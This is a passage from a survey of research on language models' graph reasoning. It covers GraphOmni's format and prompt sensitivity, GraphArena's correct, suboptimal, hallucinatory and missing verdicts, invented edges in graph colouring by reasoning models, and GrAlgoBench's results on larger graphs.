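Ge and colleagues checked for this problem on shortest paths by putting the edges of the correct path first. With a chain-of-thought prompt, this order gave 78.57% accuracy, compared with 67.50% for breadth-first order. An order based on the longest path did about as well as a random one. They argue that overlap with the answer can't be the only cause of the improvement, because accuracy stayed well below 100% even when the list began with the answer. That argument is weak, since a model can fail to identify the first few edges as the answer, and the test doesn't show how much of the breadth-first gain came from overlap.

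Training on graphs doesn't guarantee consistency across orders either. *GraphSOS* (2025) reports an example in which GraphGPT, a model trained on graphs whose nodes carry text, classifies a paper in a citation network correctly when the description is in one order and incorrectly when it is in another. One example can't show how often this happens.

### Changing the format and the prompt together

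A format that works well with one prompt may work badly with another. In *GraphOmni*, Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of seven formats and nine kinds of prompt on six tasks, with graphs of 5 to 30 nodes from seven random generators. The benchmark contains 241,726 queries. No format or prompt was best for every task and level of difficulty. GPT-4o's accuracy on diameter questions differed by up to 40% between combinations.

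Worked examples in the prompt gave the open-source models their highest average scores but did not consistently help the closed-source models. An automatic search for a good combination, including the choice of open-source model, tried about a quarter of the options and reached about 90% of the best accuracy on average, but only 73% for counting triangles in the largest graphs.

Some of the variation may come from how Xu and colleagues marked the answers. Their program searched for phrases such as "the diameter is", so a prompt that led a model to word its answer differently could lower the score without changing the reasoning. This might help explain why Phi-4, a 14B open model from Microsoft, scored only 45% on easy yes-or-no questions about cycles, where random guessing scored 50%.

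### Does invariance follow from competence?

One could argue that invariance needs no special attention, because a model that carries out a correct algorithm will reach the right answer whatever the nodes are named, so these inconsistencies should disappear as models improve. Herbst and colleagues accept this in principle and find that the larger models in their study are generally more robust.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the gpt-oss models are reasoning models from a different developer and so also differ from the Qwen models in training. From the smaller to the larger model in each pair, variation across formats fell from 5.41 to 3.45 points for gpt-oss, barely changed for Qwen, and rose from 9.69 to 10.51 points for G1.

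The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, on GraphOmni's task of listing nodes in the order a breadth-first search visits them. Each score is followed by the 95% confidence margin that Xu and colleagues calculated across graph types, formats and prompts. A larger margin means that a model's scores varied more between these settings.

| Model | 5–10 nodes | 10–20 nodes | 20–30 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
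| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5 ± 4.3 | 6.1 ± 1.4 | 1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4 ± 3.5 | 47.8 ± 5.3 | 22.0 ± 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 95.5 ± 0.8 | 79.4 ± 2.1 | 32.5 ± 3.9 |

On the two larger graph sizes, the 72B model varied more than the 7B model, even though it was far more accurate. The 7B model failed almost everywhere, so its results could not vary much. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini varied little on the small graphs and about five times as much on the largest. These margins also include real differences in difficulty between types of graph, so they don't measure invariance alone. But they suggest that variation is often greatest at middling accuracy and can grow as a model improves from a very low score.

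Ge and colleagues found a similar result for edge order, which had smaller effects on five open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They attribute this to the open models' weaker reasoning. A helpful order may make little difference to a model that is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

A model's skill can also depend on the format in which it learned that skill. G1-7B was about twice as accurate as Qwen-7B on the original problems, but its scores varied almost twice as much across formats. Its skill also carried over poorly to twelve new tasks that Herbst and colleagues based on eigenvalues, numbers calculated from a graph's matrix. By their main error measure, G1-7B beat Qwen-7B on seven of the twelve tasks, but it did better than always guessing the average answer on only six.

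If each question has a single right answer, a very accurate model must be consistent on most graphs. A model that is right 99% of the time over ten relabelled copies of each graph makes an average of 0.1 errors per graph, so it must get all ten copies right for at least 90% of the graphs. The average score of gpt-oss-120B on the original problems was 88%. At that accuracy, a model would average 1.2 errors per graph, so every graph could have at least one wrong answer. The model could be anywhere from almost perfectly consistent to changing its answer on every graph, and only testing it on the relabelled copies would show how consistent it is.

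## What does GraphArena call a hallucination, and how often did leading models produce one?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GraphArena*, call an answer hallucinatory if it has the right format but breaks a basic rule of the problem, such as a "clique" in which two of the nodes are not neighbours. The two strongest models they tested, both from 2024, hallucinated on about 13% of the easiest problems and about 45% of the hardest. These rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks and can fall just because a model stops giving usable answers.

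### Ten tasks on pieces of real networks

Tang and colleagues took GraphArena's graphs from five real sources, whereas most earlier benchmarks used randomly generated graphs. The sources were a network of computer scientists who have written papers together, friendships on four social networks, a knowledge graph of facts from Wikipedia, airline routes, and molecules. The researchers cut small graphs out of the large networks using a random walk, which starts at a random node, moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, and sometimes jumps back to the start. The nodes it visits most often form the new graph. Molecules are already small, so the researchers picked whole ones of the right size.

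GraphArena has 500 small and 500 large problems for each of ten tasks, or 10,000 in total. The first four tasks in the table are polynomial-time, and the other six are NP-complete. Each task has a basic requirement that an answer must meet to be feasible, and a further one it must meet to be correct.

| Task | Graphs | A feasible answer | A correct answer also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Co-authors | Names only neighbours of both given nodes | Leaves none out |
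| Shortest distance | Wikipedia facts | Is a path between the two given nodes | Has the fewest edges |
| Connected components | Friends | Names nodes from different components | Covers every component |
| Diameter | Wikipedia facts | Is a shortest path between some two nodes | Is the longest such path |
| Maximum clique | Co-authors | Names nodes that are all neighbours of one another | Is as large as possible |
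| Maximum independent set | Friends | Names nodes with no edges between them | Is as large as possible |
| Minimum vertex cover | Friends | Includes at least one end of every edge | Is as small as possible |
| Maximum common subgraph | Molecules | Picks out the same structure in both molecules | Is as large as possible |
| Graph edit distance | Molecules | Matches the atoms of two molecules one to one | Needs the fewest changes |
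| Travelling salesman | Airports | Visits every airport once and returns | Is the shortest such tour |

Large graphs have 20 to 50 nodes in the first two tasks, 15 to 30 in the next five, and 10 to 20 in the last three. Each prompt defines the task, gives one solved example and lists the edges by the names of the people, places or airports they connect. The longest prompts have about 6,000 tokens.

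Real graphs seem to be harder than random ones. When GPT-4o looked for common neighbours in small graphs, it was right 77.8% of the time on real graphs and 98.6% on random graphs of similar size. Its hallucination rate was 8.8% on the real graphs and 0.4% on the random ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that random graphs can make a model look better than it is. They matched the graphs only by size, so other differences, such as the number of edges, could explain part of the gap.

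### From a reply to one of four verdicts

A program marks each reply in three steps. It first searches the text for the proposed solution, which must be a list of nodes, not just a number. If it finds none, the answer is "missing". It then checks whether the solution meets the basic requirement, and if not, the answer is "hallucinatory". Finally, it compares each feasible answer with the best possible one, which the researchers found by exhaustive search. A match is "correct", and any other feasible answer is "suboptimal".

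One of the clique problems has four authors: Manfred Schmidt-Schauss, Manfred Schmidt-Schauß, David Sabel and Guillem Godoy. (The first two look like one person under two spellings, but the graph treats them as separate nodes.) Edges join five of the six possible pairs, and the only pair without one is Sabel and Godoy. The largest clique therefore has three nodes, the two spellings of Schmidt-Schauss plus either Sabel or Godoy. The program would mark possible replies as follows:

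- Schmidt-Schauss, Schmidt-Schauß and Sabel: correct.
- Schmidt-Schauss and Sabel: suboptimal, because they are neighbours but a larger clique exists.
- Schmidt-Schauss, Sabel and Godoy: hallucinatory, because Sabel and Godoy are not neighbours.
- "The largest clique has three authors", with no names: missing.

The third reply has the right number of authors, so a grader that checked only the size would accept it. Tang and colleagues report a real case in which the largest clique in a graph had four authors, and Llama 3 8B named four authors who did not form a clique.

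### The results from 2024

Tang and colleagues tested ten models once on each problem. The table shows the percentage of each verdict for three of these models. The "missing" percentage is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

| Model and tasks | Correct | Suboptimal | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, small polynomial-time | 82.2 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, large polynomial-time | 58.7 | 11.8 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
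| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, small NP-complete | 47.8 | 26.6 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, large NP-complete | 7.2 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, small polynomial-time | 76.9 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o, large polynomial-time | 43.5 | 15.4 | 37.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, small NP-complete | 47.3 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, large NP-complete | 6.3 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, small polynomial-time | 59.0 | 15.8 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
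| Qwen2.5 72B, large polynomial-time | 39.9 | 15.8 | 36.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, small NP-complete | 20.6 | 44.5 | 27.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, large NP-complete | 0.7 | 20.7 | 42.1 | 36.5 |

None of the ten models reached 10% accuracy on the large NP-complete tasks. The smallest models hallucinated most. On large polynomial-time tasks, the hallucination rate was 78.2% for Llama 3 8B and 84.0% for Google's Gemma 7B.

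The rise with graph size is clearest within a single task. On the diameter task, GPT-4o's hallucination rate went from 16% at 5 nodes to more than 80% at 30 nodes. One likely reason is that a feasible answer has to be a shortest path between its two ends. A model that follows real edges but overlooks a shortcut gives an infeasible answer, and a bigger graph has more possible shortcuts to overlook. Cliques have a similar problem, because a clique of 4 nodes needs 6 edges and a clique of 10 nodes needs 45, and one missing edge makes the answer infeasible.

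The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the travelling-salesman problems, the distance between every pair of airports is listed, so any tour that visits each airport once is feasible. In *NPG-Muse*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 99.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tours on the large problems were feasible, although only 2.8% were the shortest possible. On the large clique problems, 79.8% of its answers were feasible.

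Results on vertex cover were much worse. Tang and colleagues compared the models' solutions with those of three simple programs: one that picks a random feasible solution, a greedy one that takes the best-looking option at each step, and a more advanced approximation method. On small vertex-cover problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost to each of the three in exactly 82.2% of cases. A feasible answer would sometimes beat a random one and still lose to a better method, so the identical figures suggest that nearly all of the losing answers were infeasible. If so, this task accounts for more than half of the model's 25.5% hallucination rate on small NP-complete problems.

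Low accuracy can also understate how useful the answers were. On the large travelling-salesman problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a shorter tour than the random program 99.6% of the time, than the greedy program 33.2% of the time and than the approximation method 20.8% of the time. Some of the answers counted as wrong could still be useful to someone who needs a decent route rather than the shortest one.

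### How missing answers lower the hallucination rate

Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest hallucination rate of all ten models on large NP-complete tasks (42.1%), but also the lowest share of feasible answers (21.4%). These add up to only 63.5%, so the program could not extract a solution from more than a third of its replies. About two thirds of the solutions the program did extract were infeasible, compared with 45% for GPT-4o.

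In Tang and colleagues' averages, the share of missing results is below 1% in fewer than half of the 40 combinations of model and task group, although they write that missing results were rare, below 1% in most cases. Most of the other shares are only a few percent and hardly matter, but Qwen's are large enough to change its ranking.

Changing the format can have the same effect. On large travelling-salesman problems, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 12.8% when the distances were given as an edge list and 1.2% when they were given as a matrix. But 18% of the answers were missing with the matrix, so the feasible share also fell, from 87.0% to 80.6%. On shortest paths in large graphs, where few answers were missing in either format, the matrix raised the hallucination rate from 19.2% to 43.6%.

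The feasible share is therefore the better measure for comparing models, since both infeasible and missing answers lower it.

### Four attempted remedies

Tang and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the errors. The simplest was to add up to four worked examples, with written-out reasoning, to the prompts for the diameter and connected-components tasks. DeepSeek-V2 improved a lot on components after one example. GPT-4o and Mixtral gained little and sometimes got worse with more examples. The printed sample prompt for the components task uses the same graph for the worked example and the problem, so a model could copy the answer. This may be a mistake in the printed sample only, but if the experiment used such prompts, DeepSeek-V2's gain would be little evidence that worked examples help.

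They also had models write and run a program for each problem, and they fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on 10,000 additional GraphArena problems with correct solutions. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the large NP-complete tasks.

| Model | Correct | Feasible (including correct) | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in words | 6.3 | 53.4 | 43.6 | 3.0 |
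| GPT-4o, writing code | 7.9 | 46.8 | 35.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2, in words | 3.1 | 40.9 | 58.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Coder, writing code | 3.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 29.8 | 68.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, after fine-tuning | 6.2 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 22.7 |

The hallucination rate fell by 8 to 21 points in all three comparisons, and the share of feasible answers fell too. What grew was the missing share, plus a few correct answers. A program that crashes gives no answer at all, which is arguably better than a false one, but this is a weaker result than the fall in hallucinations suggests. (The DeepSeek comparison also changes the model, since the coding version had extra training on code.)

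Code helped GPT-4o more on large polynomial-time tasks, where its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 51.1% and its share of feasible answers rose slightly. On small polynomial-time tasks, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 62.7%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in copying the graph from the text and in writing the code.

Fine-tuning helped most on the easiest problems, small polynomial-time tasks, where Qwen2 7B's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 84.3% and its hallucination rate fell from 62.9% to 9.4%. The other fine-tuned model was Llama 3 8B, but its published figures are unreliable. Its scores for large polynomial-time and small NP-complete tasks are swapped compared with the main results, and its scores before fine-tuning on large NP-complete tasks match those of Gemma 7B. The Qwen2 figures are more reliable. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GraphThought*, list the fine-tuned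 model's accuracy on each task, and these numbers average to the same values.

The last remedy let GPT-4o-mini try each problem several times. In one version, a checking program picked the best of several separate answers. In the other, the model received its previous answers and their results as hints. More attempts greatly reduced hallucinations on three large-graph tasks, but accuracy improved mainly on the simplest one, connected components.

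The checking program alone should reduce hallucinations, even if the model reasons no better. GPT-4o-mini gave infeasible answers to 55.4% of the large NP-complete problems. If every attempt had that chance of failure, independently of the others, all four attempts would be infeasible only about 9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the checker could discard any infeasible answers and keep a feasible one. Finding the best possible solution is much harder, because the checker can only choose among the answers it gets.

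### Is an impossible answer a hallucination?

A hallucination usually means something a model makes up, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper. Some GraphArena errors fit this description. For example, a model that calls Schmidt-Schauss, Sabel and Godoy a clique implies that Sabel and Godoy have worked together, but the prompt lists no edge between them.

Other infeasible answers involve no invention. Take the ring with edges 0-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 0-3. If a model gives {0, 1} as a vertex cover, it leaves edge 2-3 uncovered. If it gives {0, 1} as an independent set, it has overlooked edge 0-1, which the prompt lists. If it gives 0-1-2-3 as a longest shortest path, all three edges are real, but nodes 0 and 3 are neighbours, so the path isn't a shortest one. All three answers fail the feasibility check, as does a tour that omits an airport.

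Infeasible and suboptimal answers both make false claims about a graph that the model has in front of it, so falsehood alone isn't a reason to call only the infeasible ones hallucinations. For example, a model gives a false but merely suboptimal answer when it presents a clique of three as the largest in a graph that has one of four. The boundary between the two verdicts depends on which rule the answer breaks, so it can't separate invention from other errors.

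The final answer alone also gives little information about how the mistake arose. The model may have misread an edge, lost its place in a search or guessed. In a shortest-path example from Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B wrote partway through its working that node 4 had no edges, although the prompt joined it to node 7. Finding errors like this, or edges that a model has made up, requires reading the working as well as the answer.

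The word "hallucination" affects which remedy seems natural. Tang and colleagues observe, when introducing their fine-tuning experiment, that models often hallucinate about facts that were rare in their training data, and they suggest that graph problems are a similar case. However, a graph problem contains every fact needed to solve it. The training data may instead lack practice in carrying out long searches without a mistake. "Infeasible" is a more accurate name for these answers, but "hallucinated" has spread, and Wang, Chen and colleagues also use it for solutions that break a problem's constraints.

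### Later scores on the same tasks

Later studies mostly report only accuracy, not how often newer models gave infeasible answers. The table compares average accuracy in per cent. The first two rows come from Tang and colleagues. The other three are averages of the task scores published by Huang and colleagues, who added worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompts for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on such reasoning to make Llama-GT.

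| Model | Polynomial-time, small | Polynomial-time, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, worked examples | 74.5 | 44.3 | 39.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, worked examples | 96.0 | 82.9 | 49.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-GT | 98.8 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 39.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 did far better than the 2024 models on polynomial-time tasks, though it solved only 44.8% of the diameter problems on large graphs. Part of its lead may come from the prompts, since the worked examples alone more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on large NP-complete tasks. The examples helped most with independent sets, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on large graphs rose from 1.4% to 22.6%.

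Llama-GT's 39.3% is also an average of very different results. It solved 90.0% of the large independent-set problems, 74.4% of the vertex covers and 63.4% of the cliques, but under 4% in each of the other three NP-complete tasks.

Wang, Chen and colleagues provide the most informative results for reasoning models, because they report feasibility as well as accuracy. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on three of the NP-complete tasks. On small graphs, it solved 89.4% of the travelling-salesman problems, 70.2% of the edit-distance problems and 96.2% of the clique problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 45.4%, 37.2% and 62.2%. On large graphs, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell to 7.6%, 7.4% and 64.6%.

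GraphArena's large-clique results show that one model can be much more accurate than another and still give more infeasible answers. QwQ-32B found the largest clique in 64.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19.0%, but only 74.6% of QwQ-32B's answers were feasible, compared with 79.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. When QwQ-32B named a real clique, it was the largest one 87% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

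Wang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in NPG-Muse-7B, a small model they trained partly on QwQ-32B's correct answers. Across the three tasks on large graphs, it was more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.1% against 8.4%), but fewer of its answers were feasible (78.4% against 87.7%). The researchers suggest that closed models put more weight on satisfying the constraints, while their own models search more deeply for the best solution. Unfinished answers could also explain some of the gap. They found that models trained on long chains of thought sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, and their feasibility figures don't separate missing answers from impossible ones.

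Training a model to reason at length was not enough to make it good at large NP-complete problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, solved only 1.5% of them in tests by Guo and colleagues. Their own G1-7B, trained on other graph problems, solved 8.5%.

There appear to be no published GraphArena scores for the leading models of late 2026. Among newer benchmarks, *GraphVerse* (2026) reuses many of GraphArena's tasks but presents the graphs as images, and *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tests models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini on its own set of problems.

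The highest scores on GraphArena so far come from an old model, GPT-4o-mini, writing programs. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had it first design an algorithm without seeing the particular graph, then turn the algorithm into code. On nine of the ten tasks (they left out edit distance), its accuracy was 99.6% on small graphs and 95.4% on large ones, compared with 53.5% and 16.6% when it reasoned in words. Its only clear weakness was finding common subgraphs in large molecules, where it scored 68.6%.

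## Do reasoning models invent edges that the prompt does not contain?

Reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 did invent edges, and for some of them this could explain most of their wrong answers on a small graph-colouring task. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found this by reading the models' reasoning as well as marking their answers. They counted only edges that a model treated as part of the graph but the prompt did not list, so they use "hallucination" more narrowly than GraphArena does.

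### How one extra edge changes the answer

A graph with four nodes and every possible edge except 2-3 can be coloured with three colours. Node 0 can be red, node 1 green, and nodes 2 and 3 both blue. If a model wrongly treats 2-3 as an edge, all four nodes become neighbours of one another and need four colours. The model will then conclude that three colours aren't enough, even if it makes no other mistake.

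An invented edge adds a constraint, so by itself it can only cause a model to wrongly say that a colourable graph is impossible to colour. Any colouring that satisfies the extra constraint is also valid for the real graph, and a graph that is impossible to colour stays impossible with one more edge. A forgotten edge removes a constraint, so it can lead a model to give two neighbours the same colour or to offer a colouring for a graph that has none.

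### Eight nodes and four colours

Heyman and Zylberberg's main set has 500 graphs with eight nodes, 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23. The task is to colour the nodes with four colours or say that this is impossible. Four colours are enough for 306 of the graphs. Each problem appears both as a mathematical question about nodes numbered 0 to 7 and as a question about eight people, from Alice to Heather, who are going to a party and don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends.

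The models were OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. Each model attempted each version of each problem five times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable problems in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the shirt version. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the mathematical version; in the shirt version, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five.

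For almost every model, most errors were false claims that a problem was impossible. Models could make this error by inventing edges or by ending their search too early, which was the researchers' first guess. Earlier in the year, in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) used a simple program that tried to colour each graph 10,000 times, one node at a time and without changing earlier choices. A low success rate meant that solving the problem probably required trying several possibilities. On the mathematical version of the eight-node problems, DeepSeek-R1's error rate was about 3% where the program succeeded in 50–90% of its attempts and 10.5% where it succeeded in less than half. For o1-mini, the rate rose from about 4.5% to 16%.

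But graphs with more edges were harder for the program, and the models also made more errors on them. To separate difficulty from edge count, Heyman and Zylberberg later compared graphs with the same number of edges, either 19 or 20. Both models then tended to make fewer errors on the graphs that were harder for the program. The researchers could not explain this reversal, but they dropped the claim that difficult searches were the main cause.

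Invented edges would explain why the number of edges matters. A graph with many edges has few valid colourings, so one invented edge can easily rule out all of them.

### Invented edges in the models' working

Heyman and Zylberberg looked for invented edges by writing programs that scanned the responses for statements about edges, and they checked by hand the ones that appeared false. When a model had wrongly called a problem impossible, they also tested whether that answer would have been right if the model's invented edges had been real.

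This was true of 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false claims of impossibility in the mathematical version, and of 15 of Gemini's 16 in the shirt version. But it was true of only 17 of the 143 that Grok 3 Mini made at low effort in the mathematical version, so most of that model's errors need another explanation. The smaller samples are also weaker evidence than they look, because each model tried each problem five times. Gemini's 16 errors could come from as few as four graphs, and some of its repeated responses were identical word for word.

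The counts of responses with invented edges are lower bounds. Checking by hand removed false alarms, but the programs could still miss a false statement with unusual wording. Some models' chains of thought were also hidden, so for Gemini and o3-mini at high effort, Heyman and Zylberberg could search only the explanation that came with the answer. They left out o1-mini and the lower settings of o3-mini, whose explanations were too brief.

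The share of errors *caused* by invented edges is harder to determine and could be lower than these counts suggest. A chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and an explanation written afterwards may be a rationalisation. A model could decide for some other reason that a problem is impossible, then invent an edge that would make it impossible. Many responses contained an invented edge but still reached the right answer, sometimes because the model noticed its mistake.

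An older experiment shows why the direction of cause is a concern. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, to check 500 colourings. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, typically by picking two nodes of the same colour and saying an edge joined them when none did. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time.

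The prompt required GPT-4 to name the same-coloured nodes that shared an edge if the colouring was wrong. The false edge may therefore have resulted from the verdict, since GPT-4 needed an edge to name whenever it rejected a colouring. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced the wrong rejections to 71 of 118. The false objections also made GPT-4's answers worse. When it revised its colourings using its own criticism, the share of problems it solved fell from 16% to 2%.

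### A test built around the edge 6-7

Heyman and Zylberberg could test the cause from final answers alone because the models invented some edges more often than others. The graphs were random, so every pair of nodes was about equally likely to lack an edge. But in the mathematical version, the models generally invented edge 6-7 most often, and 5-6 and 5-7 were also common. In the shirt version, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people.

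The researchers made two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, all with 20 to 23 edges. The first set was otherwise random. In the second, every graph lacked the edge 6-7, and adding that edge would make the graph impossible to colour. A model that invents the edge 6-7 and acts on it should therefore fail more often on the second set.

For almost all models and both versions, the error rate was higher on the first new set than on the main set's colourable problems, and higher still on the second new set. Most of the exceptions were models that made very few errors. The share of false claims of impossibility that invented edges could explain changed most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort. It was small on the main set and much larger on the second new set.

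The first rise may partly reflect the larger number of edges. The second is better evidence, because both new sets have the same numbers of edges, but the way the researchers chose the graphs complicates it. A missing edge is critical if adding it would make the colouring impossible. Under random numbering, a graph with four critical edges is four times as likely to have one at 6-7 as a graph with only one critical edge. The second set therefore favours graphs with many critical edges, on which a model that invented edges completely at random would also do worse. The result supports the idea that invented edges cause errors, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the preference for 6-7.

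Heyman and Zylberberg also gave o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, 500 harder problems with twelve nodes and six colours. Error rates were much higher than on eight nodes, but no more than a few per cent. Most errors were again false claims that a problem was impossible. Invented edges could explain most of these claims, except for Grok 3 Mini in the mathematical version, where they could explain 9 of 24. Both models now most often invented the edge between nodes 10 and 11 (Kathy and Larry in the shirt version).

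### Could renaming the nodes change the answer?

The edge invented most often moved from 6-7 to 10-11, so the error seems to depend on which nodes come last rather than on particular numbers. If so, renaming the nodes could change a model's answer. Suppose a model tends to invent the edge 2-3 in the four-node example and so wrongly calls the problem impossible. If the nodes are renamed so that the missing edge is 0-1, then 2-3 is a real edge and the same tendency does no harm.

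This is an inference from where the invented edges cluster, because Heyman and Zylberberg did not compare a model's answers to the same graph under different node names. One of their easier sets, on colouring four nodes with two colours, contains every possible naming of each graph, but no model got more than about 2% of it wrong, which leaves too few errors for a comparison.

The order of the edge list could also be responsible. The sample prompts list the edges in sorted order, with the lower-numbered node first, so 6-7, if present, comes last. Node 7's edges are also scattered through the list, unlike node 0's, so a model may miss some of them whatever the node is called. Shuffling the edges without renaming the nodes would help separate these explanations. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest only that models may represent numbers or orderings poorly, so that later items are easier to confuse.

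Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, come closest to testing whether renumbering a graph's nodes makes models invent nodes or edges. When they renumbered the nodes of Erdős problems and shuffled the edges, G1-7B's accuracy fell by 15 points. They also measured how often models mentioned nonexistent nodes or edges, but they do not report whether renumbering changed that rate.

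### Forgotten edges

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, because it is hard to tell from a model's text that it has overlooked one. They infer that models forget edges much less often than they invent them, since few answers contained the errors that forgetting would cause. However, models may forget edges often and correct most of the resulting errors, because they can quickly check a finished colouring against the edge list. They have no similarly quick way to check a claim that no valid colouring exists.

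In path-finding, forgetting an edge can make a model say that there is no path, and inventing one can make it report a path that does not exist. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, read DeepSeek-R1's working for 40 wrong answers on graphs with more than 900 nodes. The table shows how many contained each mistake. One answer could contain several.

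| Mistake in the working | 20 false "no path" answers | 20 incorrect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary edge partway through | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge from the starting node | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

DeepSeek-R1 clearly left out edges, at least on graphs this large, and 11 of the 20 incorrect paths involved both an invented edge and one omitted partway through. Rameshkumar and colleagues also counted how often a model's output contained a non-existent edge. The rate exceeded 50% in some settings, but it was much lower for the reasoning models than for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A low rate can be misleading, because a model that wrongly answers "no path" gives no path that could contain a false edge.

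The balance between added and dropped edges also varies between models. *A Spectral Theory of Distortion in LLM Graph Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test in which three small models reconstructed graphs from which some edges had been withheld. Llama 3.1 added 430 false edges and dropped 54 of the 2,364 in the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 added 3 and dropped 40. The task encourages models to add edges, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they would invent edges when the prompt gives the whole graph.

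### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to repeat Heyman and Zylberberg's experiment on the leading models of late 2025 or 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) covers GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and includes graph-colouring problems, but its marking program checks only the final colouring, so it can't detect an edge that a model invented in its reasoning.

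*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In more than a dozen of 70 problems written as logical formulas, Gemini 3.1 recognised that the formulas encoded a graph-colouring problem and reasoned about it as one. In one case, it worked out the graph from the formulas and solved the problem correctly. Inferring a graph from formulas is harder than reading a list of edges, but a few successes can't show how often the model invents an edge.

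## How does accuracy fall as graphs grow, and where do the newest models stand?

Accuracy falls steeply as graphs grow, but the size at which models start to fail has risen a lot since 2024. GPT-4o gave infeasible answers to more than 80% of GraphArena's diameter problems at 30 nodes. On a different set of problems, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from 2025, solved 97% of those with 31 to 50 nodes but fewer than half of those with more than 120. By July 2026, the best models scored about 79% on searches through graph descriptions a million tokens long.

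### Nine tasks on graphs of up to 160 nodes

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* introduced GrAlgoBench, a benchmark of 2,700 problems in six size bands. The smallest graphs have 8 to 15 nodes and about 19 edges on average, and the largest have 121 to 160 nodes and about 408 edges. As in GraphArena, the graphs are pieces of real networks, such as streets, airline routes and links between Wikipedia articles. The researchers grouped nine tasks into three families by the kind of algorithm models mostly used to solve them.

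| Family | What the model has to find |
|---|---|
| Enumeration (check every candidate) | The highest degree; the weight of the heaviest triangle; the size of the largest clique |
| Exploration (search the graph) | The number of paths in a tree that exceed a given total weight; the number of nodes within k steps of a given node; the diameter |
| Intuition (make the best choice at each step) | The size of the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours; the weight of a minimum spanning tree; the node that can reach the fewest others within a given distance |

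(A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes.)

Most models answered each problem eight times, but four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered four times. The researchers measured majority accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if the model's most common answer is right, and best-of-k accuracy, which counts it as solved if any of the model's k answers is right.

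Majority accuracy can be far below best-of-eight accuracy. Qwen3-32B's majority accuracy was 98% on the smallest graphs, 63% at 31–50 nodes and 27% at 81–120 nodes. Its best-of-eight accuracy for the same sizes was 100%, 87% and 59%.

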